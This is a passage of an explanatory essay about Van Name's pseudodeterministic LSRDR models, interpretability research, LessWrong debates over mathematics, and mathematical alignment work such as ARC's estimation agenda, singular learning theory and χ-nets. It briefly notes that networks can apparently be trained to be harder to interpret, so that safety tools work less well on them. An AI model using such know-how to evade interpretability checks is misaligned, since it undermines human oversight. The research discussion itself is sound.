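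Outside language, Van Name has trained multilayer pseudodeterministic models for classification and models that measure the security of block ciphers. Van Name says LSRDRs can also solve the clique problem in the average case. The problem is to find a large group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for every instance would give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. Solving average instances is a much weaker result.

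Van Name has not managed to make pseudodeterministic versions of transformers or of convolutional networks, the standard design for images. One difficulty is that engineers usually update a network's weights using a small random batch of data. Van Name finds uniqueness harder to achieve this way and thinks each update might have to use all the training data, which would take far too much computation for a language model trained on trillions of words. Van Name expects that pseudodeterministic AI would require rebuilding the field "from the very beginning" and is not sure that all of it would work.

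In the 2025 thread on computing LSRDRs without gradients, a reader asked whether LSRDRs were meant to replace neural networks and what interpretability researchers would gain from them. The reader wanted an LSRDR compared with a transformer's embedding on both performance and interpretability, and said that even a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, would be useful. Van Name replied that a fair comparison should also include tasks that suit LSRDRs, such as evaluating ciphers and solving NP-complete problems. Van Name later linked to a post on a word embedding made of matrices, with a proof that describes all its optima.

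Van Name's point about the choice of tasks was reasonable, but the thread ended without the comparison. The reader had also mentioned work on tensor networks, another family of models built by multiplying tables of numbers. These had performed nearly as well as neural networks on a harder version of MNIST. A similar result for LSRDRs would support Van Name's case more strongly than another mathematical example.

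### What interpretability research has achieved

Mechanistic interpretability has explained some small networks very well. One example that Mckernon mentions is Neel Nanda's analysis of a network that does modular arithmetic, which is addition on a clock face. The network had learned to treat numbers as angles and to combine them with the identity

$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)=\cos\big(w(a+b)\big).$$

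Networks with different starting weights end up with different values of $w$ but use the same method. They therefore contain random information of the kind Van Name objects to, but it did not prevent an explanation.

Nobody has explained a large language model this completely, and sceptics doubt that anyone can. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by an interpretability researcher, sets out their reasons and answers them. Some think that quality and interpretability inevitably conflict. Others think that as a system grows more complex, faithful explanations of it do too, until they are useless. If these sceptics are right, Van Name's models would also become uninterpretable once they could do as much as a language model.

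Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models fully but had moved away from that hope by 2025. Nanda doesn't expect current methods, including interpretability, to provide highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems, but still considers interpretability worth the investment as one of several layers of defence. This aim is more modest than the one Van Name criticises, and random detail is less of an obstacle to it, because a tool that catches some dangerous behaviour is useful even if much of the network remains unexplained. But Van Name's own small experiments suggest that people can train networks to be harder to interpret, so the tools may work less well on some networks than on others.

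Researchers are also trying new ways to break networks into parts. In AXRP's *41* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lee Sharkey described attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector that is the sum of simpler vectors, one for each mechanism in the network. The simpler vectors start random, and training adjusts them until they add up to the network's weights.

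Van Name's complaint about random starts therefore applies to this tool as well as to sparse autoencoders. A decomposition method with a unique optimum would give every researcher the same list of parts, and Van Name would accept that sort of better tool as second best.

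## The charge that the alignment community neglects mathematics

Van Name thinks so few people work on models like LSRDRs because the alignment community dislikes the mathematics that such models need, and cites the low scores of Van Name's own technical posts on LessWrong as evidence. Most of the argument took place in two threads, one about recruiting Terence Tao and one about apologising as a skill for rationalists.

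### The Tao thread

The thread started with a draft email asking Tao to consider working on alignment. The draft stressed the urgency of the problem and mentioned that leaders of AI research organisations wanted Tao's help. Some readers found it pushy, and one said it should link to technical arguments instead of introductory courses.

Van Name's objection was that the email contained no mathematical problem. To interest someone like Tao, the sender would have to be a competent mathematician with a precise question, and would have to care about the answer. Van Name then offered some questions about random matrices, a subject on which Tao has written a book:

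- How well can a list of small matrices approximate a list of large random ones?
- If $A_1,\dots,A_r$ are fixed matrices and $U_1,\dots,U_r$ are random, what do the eigenvalues of $A_1\otimes U_1+\cdots+A_r\otimes U_r$ look like?
- How well can small matrices approximate the list of matrices that make up a random tensor?

For the eigenvalues, Van Name had a conjecture based on computer experiments. The circular law is a theorem about a large matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If the matrix has $d$ rows, its eigenvalues spread almost evenly over a disc of radius $\sqrt d$ in the complex plane. Van Name's experiments suggested that the eigenvalues of the sum also fill a disc evenly, with a radius proportional to

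$$\rho_2(A_1,\dots,A_r)=\rho(A_1\otimes A_1+\cdots+A_r\otimes A_r)^{1/2}.$$

Van Name asked for a proof. A quick check, not taken from the thread, supports part of the conjecture. If the $A_k$ are single numbers $a_k$ and the $U_k$ are Gaussian, the sum is one random matrix whose entries have variance $a_1^2+\cdots+a_r^2$. The circular law then gives a radius of $\sqrt d\,\rho_2$, as Van Name expected.

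For larger matrices, the conjecture needs an extra condition. With the earlier pair of diagonal matrices, whose diagonals are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the sum splits into two blocks, $2U_1$ and $U_2$. Half the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius $2\sqrt d$ and the other half fill one of radius $\sqrt d$, so they are five times as dense in the inner disc as in the ring around it. The outer radius still fits Van Name's formula, but the eigenvalues are not evenly spread. A specialist would probably notice this quickly and ask which fixed matrices do obey the law, so it is reasonable to send the question to a mathematician.

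The question about approximation also needed some editing. Van Name divides the best fitness by $\rho_2(A_1,\dots,A_r)$ to get the similarity score, and says that a lower score means less randomness. It should mean more randomness, because small matrices approximate random lists badly. For a hundred real 100 by 100 Gaussian matrices and $d=1$, a standard bound keeps the score below about 0.3, whereas the first diagonal example scored 1.

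Van Name also advised looking for less famous mathematicians in relevant specialities, who would be easier to contact and might have more specific things to contribute. Another reader similarly suggested approaching young people who had done impressive technical work and were much less busy than Tao. The thread included a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, that advisers always said nobody could pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that didn't interest them. One reader doubted this, pointing to mathematicians who had left universities for hedge funds, but still thought the draft email would fail.

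Lastly, Van Name suggested that more mathematical AI systems would attract more mathematicians. Van Name also complained about massive downvotes on the technical posts, although this comment ended with a positive score.

### The dispute over karma

In the thread on apologising, Van Name said that the community should admit a weakness of its own, its lack of appreciation for mathematics. He again cited the downvotes as evidence. Another reader looked up some of the posts and offered a different explanation.

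According to this reader, one post read like the middle of a longer article. It had an approachable title followed by dense mathematics, and it never explained what problem the work addressed or what anyone would gain from it. The reader would have had to spend hours understanding nearly all the mathematics before asking a useful question. The reader found a later post, which had an introduction and a summary, much more interesting. They could skip the hard parts, take Van Name's word for them and still learn something. Many people on the site work in software and know advanced concepts without knowing the notation, so they tend to stay silent when a post looks like a research paper.

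The reader agreed that the mathematics mattered and that people needed persuading to use more rigour, and said that respected members of the community had made the same point. But people vote on readability and relevance as well as content. Van Name's lowest-scoring post had a neutral score from three votes besides Van Name's own, which the reader thought was far too small a sample to show that everyone hated mathematics.

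Van Name answered the questions about purpose by citing the objection about random information and the aim of building more mathematical models. Van Name had kept the posts short, with little more than a fitness function and some observations, and had left out proofs because the results were experimental. The examples used random complex matrices small enough for the code to run quickly but large enough to show typical behaviour. The reader replied that these answers belonged at the start of the posts.

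Van Name also defended the main concepts as basic tools of machine learning:

- The tensor product is useful when data have a structure of their own, which a model's weights should then share. Convolutional networks already benefit from respecting the layout of an image.
- The trace, the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues, measures how far the matrix maps vectors onto themselves. If $v$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the trace of $A$ is the average of $\langle Av,v\rangle$.
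- The spectral radius helps to show whether a repeated process settles down. Close to a fixed point, each step multiplies the remaining error by a matrix. If its spectral radius is 0.9, fifty steps typically cut the error to about half a per cent, but if it is above 1, the error generally grows.

Van Name is right about all three, and they are much easier to learn than the internals of GPT-4, but the reader had never disputed their value. When the reader pointed out how few votes there were, Van Name replied that one has to judge by the available data and blamed the karma system for scores based on so few votes. That criticism is fair, but it also weakens the scores as evidence for Van Name's charge. The exchange ended when Van Name declined to explain the reasoning further and the reader, who felt that Van Name had no interest in discussion, downvoted much of the thread.

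In 2025, the reader who asked for a comparison with a transformer gave similar advice. Van Name should begin with a result, such as the word embedding, then show that repeated training gives the same model with less noise than a neural network, and only then present the mathematics. That order would let mathematicians quickly tell whether the post was worth their time, and other readers could pass it on to them. The reader also recommended two papers on tensor networks by people who, the reader thought, probably read LessWrong.

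Van Name did not take this up, and thought that a fitness function that people can maximise without gradients, and that can solve hard problems in the average case, should have been reason enough to read the post. Van Name also considered popularity a poor guide to quality and didn't want to collaborate with people who were unwilling to read the work. Van Name had been more receptive on another occasion, thanking a commenter for advice and promising to keep in mind how much mathematics readers would need.

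These exchanges confuse the claim that readers undervalued Van Name's posts with the claim that the community undervalues mathematics in general. The posts may well have deserved more attention. After a short explanation, the 2025 reader thought LSRDRs seemed useful. But it is unclear from a handful of votes whether readers rejected the mathematics or never reached it, and without the comparison that reader asked for, it is hard to know what they missed.

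### Mathematical research on alignment

The broader claim is easier to test, because several groups do mathematical research on alignment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to analyse a model's weights to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, without needing to see it happen in a test. ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, concerns networks with random weights. ARC conjectures that for every network design and level of precision, some method can use the weights to estimate the average output at least as well, on average, as running the network on sampled inputs.

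ARC illustrates the difference with prime factors. Let $\lambda(i)$ be 1 if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and suppose the task is to estimate the average of $\lambda$ over all numbers up to $2^{30}$. If 520 of 1,000 randomly sampled numbers have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number, ordinary sampling would put the average at 0.04. ARC's method instead presumes that the values are balanced and unrelated, so the sample is no evidence about the other numbers, and the estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. The true average is much closer to zero than 0.04 is, so the presumption works well here, but it would fail if the values had a hidden pattern.

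ARC has a method that beats sampling for plain layered networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into the weights. An ARC researcher, speaking personally, said they did not fully understand a single nontrivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher said good examples could be a "huge win" and continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

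Van Name sees random information as the main obstacle to understanding a network, but ARC sees random weights as the easy case. The two views are compatible, since an estimate of a network's average output doesn't have to explain what its parts do. ARC's research also fits Van Name's advice about recruiting mathematicians, because its problems are precise enough to give to academics, who can each study a type of function they already know well.

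Singular learning theory, which came up earlier in the exchange about isomorphic networks, has a different aim. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, presented it as an explanation of why large networks do well on new data when classical statistics predicts that they will overfit. The theory compares regions of possible weights by a quantity called the free energy, which is approximately

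$$F_n=nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_n(w^*)$ is the lowest average loss in the region. The volume of weights with a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. With a single weight $w$, a loss of $w^2$ gives $\lambda=1/2$, and the flatter $w^4$ gives $\lambda=1/4$.

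Learning favours the region with the lowest free energy. If one region has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a learning coefficient lower by 10, learning favours the simpler region until there are about 9,100 examples, and the more accurate one after that. The theory treats large sets of equally good weights as part of the reason networks work, whereas Van Name regards the lack of a single answer as a defect.

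The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which gives a probability to every setting of the weights. Engineers do not train networks this way. Hoogland acknowledged the gap and said researchers have to test the predictions on real networks. A former mathematician argued on LessWrong that the problem was more serious. The formula is only guaranteed to hold with enough data, and in the worst case the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of weights. A different theory had made successful predictions for networks that learn modular addition, and the main term in its free energy was irrational, whereas $\lambda$ has to be rational. The critic still admired much of the experimental work. Detailed arguments like this are hard to reconcile with the idea that the community dislikes mathematics.

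There is better support for the milder charge that people may respect mathematical research without giving anyone the means to do it. Another LessWrong writer had called for a mathematical theory of interpretability and wanted mathematicians to be free to choose questions that interested them, without having to show a link to intelligent agents each time. When a reader asked about progress, the writer had made hardly any. The work was slow, too few people were doing it, and it offered little job security.

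By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that could have made a mathematician's career, and some senior mathematicians were leaving for AI companies. In a LessWrong thread that year about how to reach them, one participant announced a public collection of open problems in AI safety, with more than 100 pages of material generated by Claude and GPT. Another doubted that such problems would help, since many were too vague or too hard. Van Name had made much the same point in the Tao thread about the need for precise questions.

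Most of this research takes neural networks as given, whereas Van Name wants to replace them. The alignment community could therefore value mathematics highly and still neglect the kind Van Name considers most important.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025), one of the papers that the reader recommended in 2025, comes much closer to Van Name's aims. It introduces the χ-net, a network that people can analyse with linear algebra. Each layer computes two linear functions of its input, $Ax$ and $Bx$, and multiplies them entry by entry, so three layers compute polynomials of degree at most 8.

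Dooms and colleagues tested χ-nets with one to four layers on SVHN, the harder version of MNIST that the reader had mentioned. The χ-nets were between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same depth. With three layers, the χ-net scored 85.4 per cent and the ordinary network 87.3 per cent. They then used an algorithm to rank the directions inside the three-layer χ-net by their importance to the whole network, and found that they could remove about 70 per cent of the dimensions without losing accuracy. When they traced the main eigenvector for each digit back to the image, it looked like a typical example of that digit.

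This is a spectral method in Van Name's sense, and it comes with the kind of performance table the reader had wanted for LSRDRs. But a χ-net is still a neural network, and its design doesn't guarantee that separate training runs reach the same model. Dooms and colleagues also expected deeper models to be harder to interpret fully.

The other recommended paper, *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orus, 2025), makes a more general case. It proposes replacing a large weight matrix with a chain of small tensors. For example, a 4096-by-4096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, but a chain of four tensors with connections of size 16 needs only about 35,000. The saving is possible only if the matrix has suitable structure. The chain isn't unique, because inserting a matrix and its inverse at any connection leaves the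 result unchanged.

Hamreras and colleagues eventually hope to represent the data and activations as tensors too, much as Van Name wants to represent words as matrices. They thought mainstream deep learning had paid too little attention to tensor methods. That was still largely true of interpretability research in August 2026, when the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) discussed only three substantive works on interpretability. Van Name therefore has a good case that researchers have neglected this branch of mathematics, but the neglect extends well beyond LessWrong.
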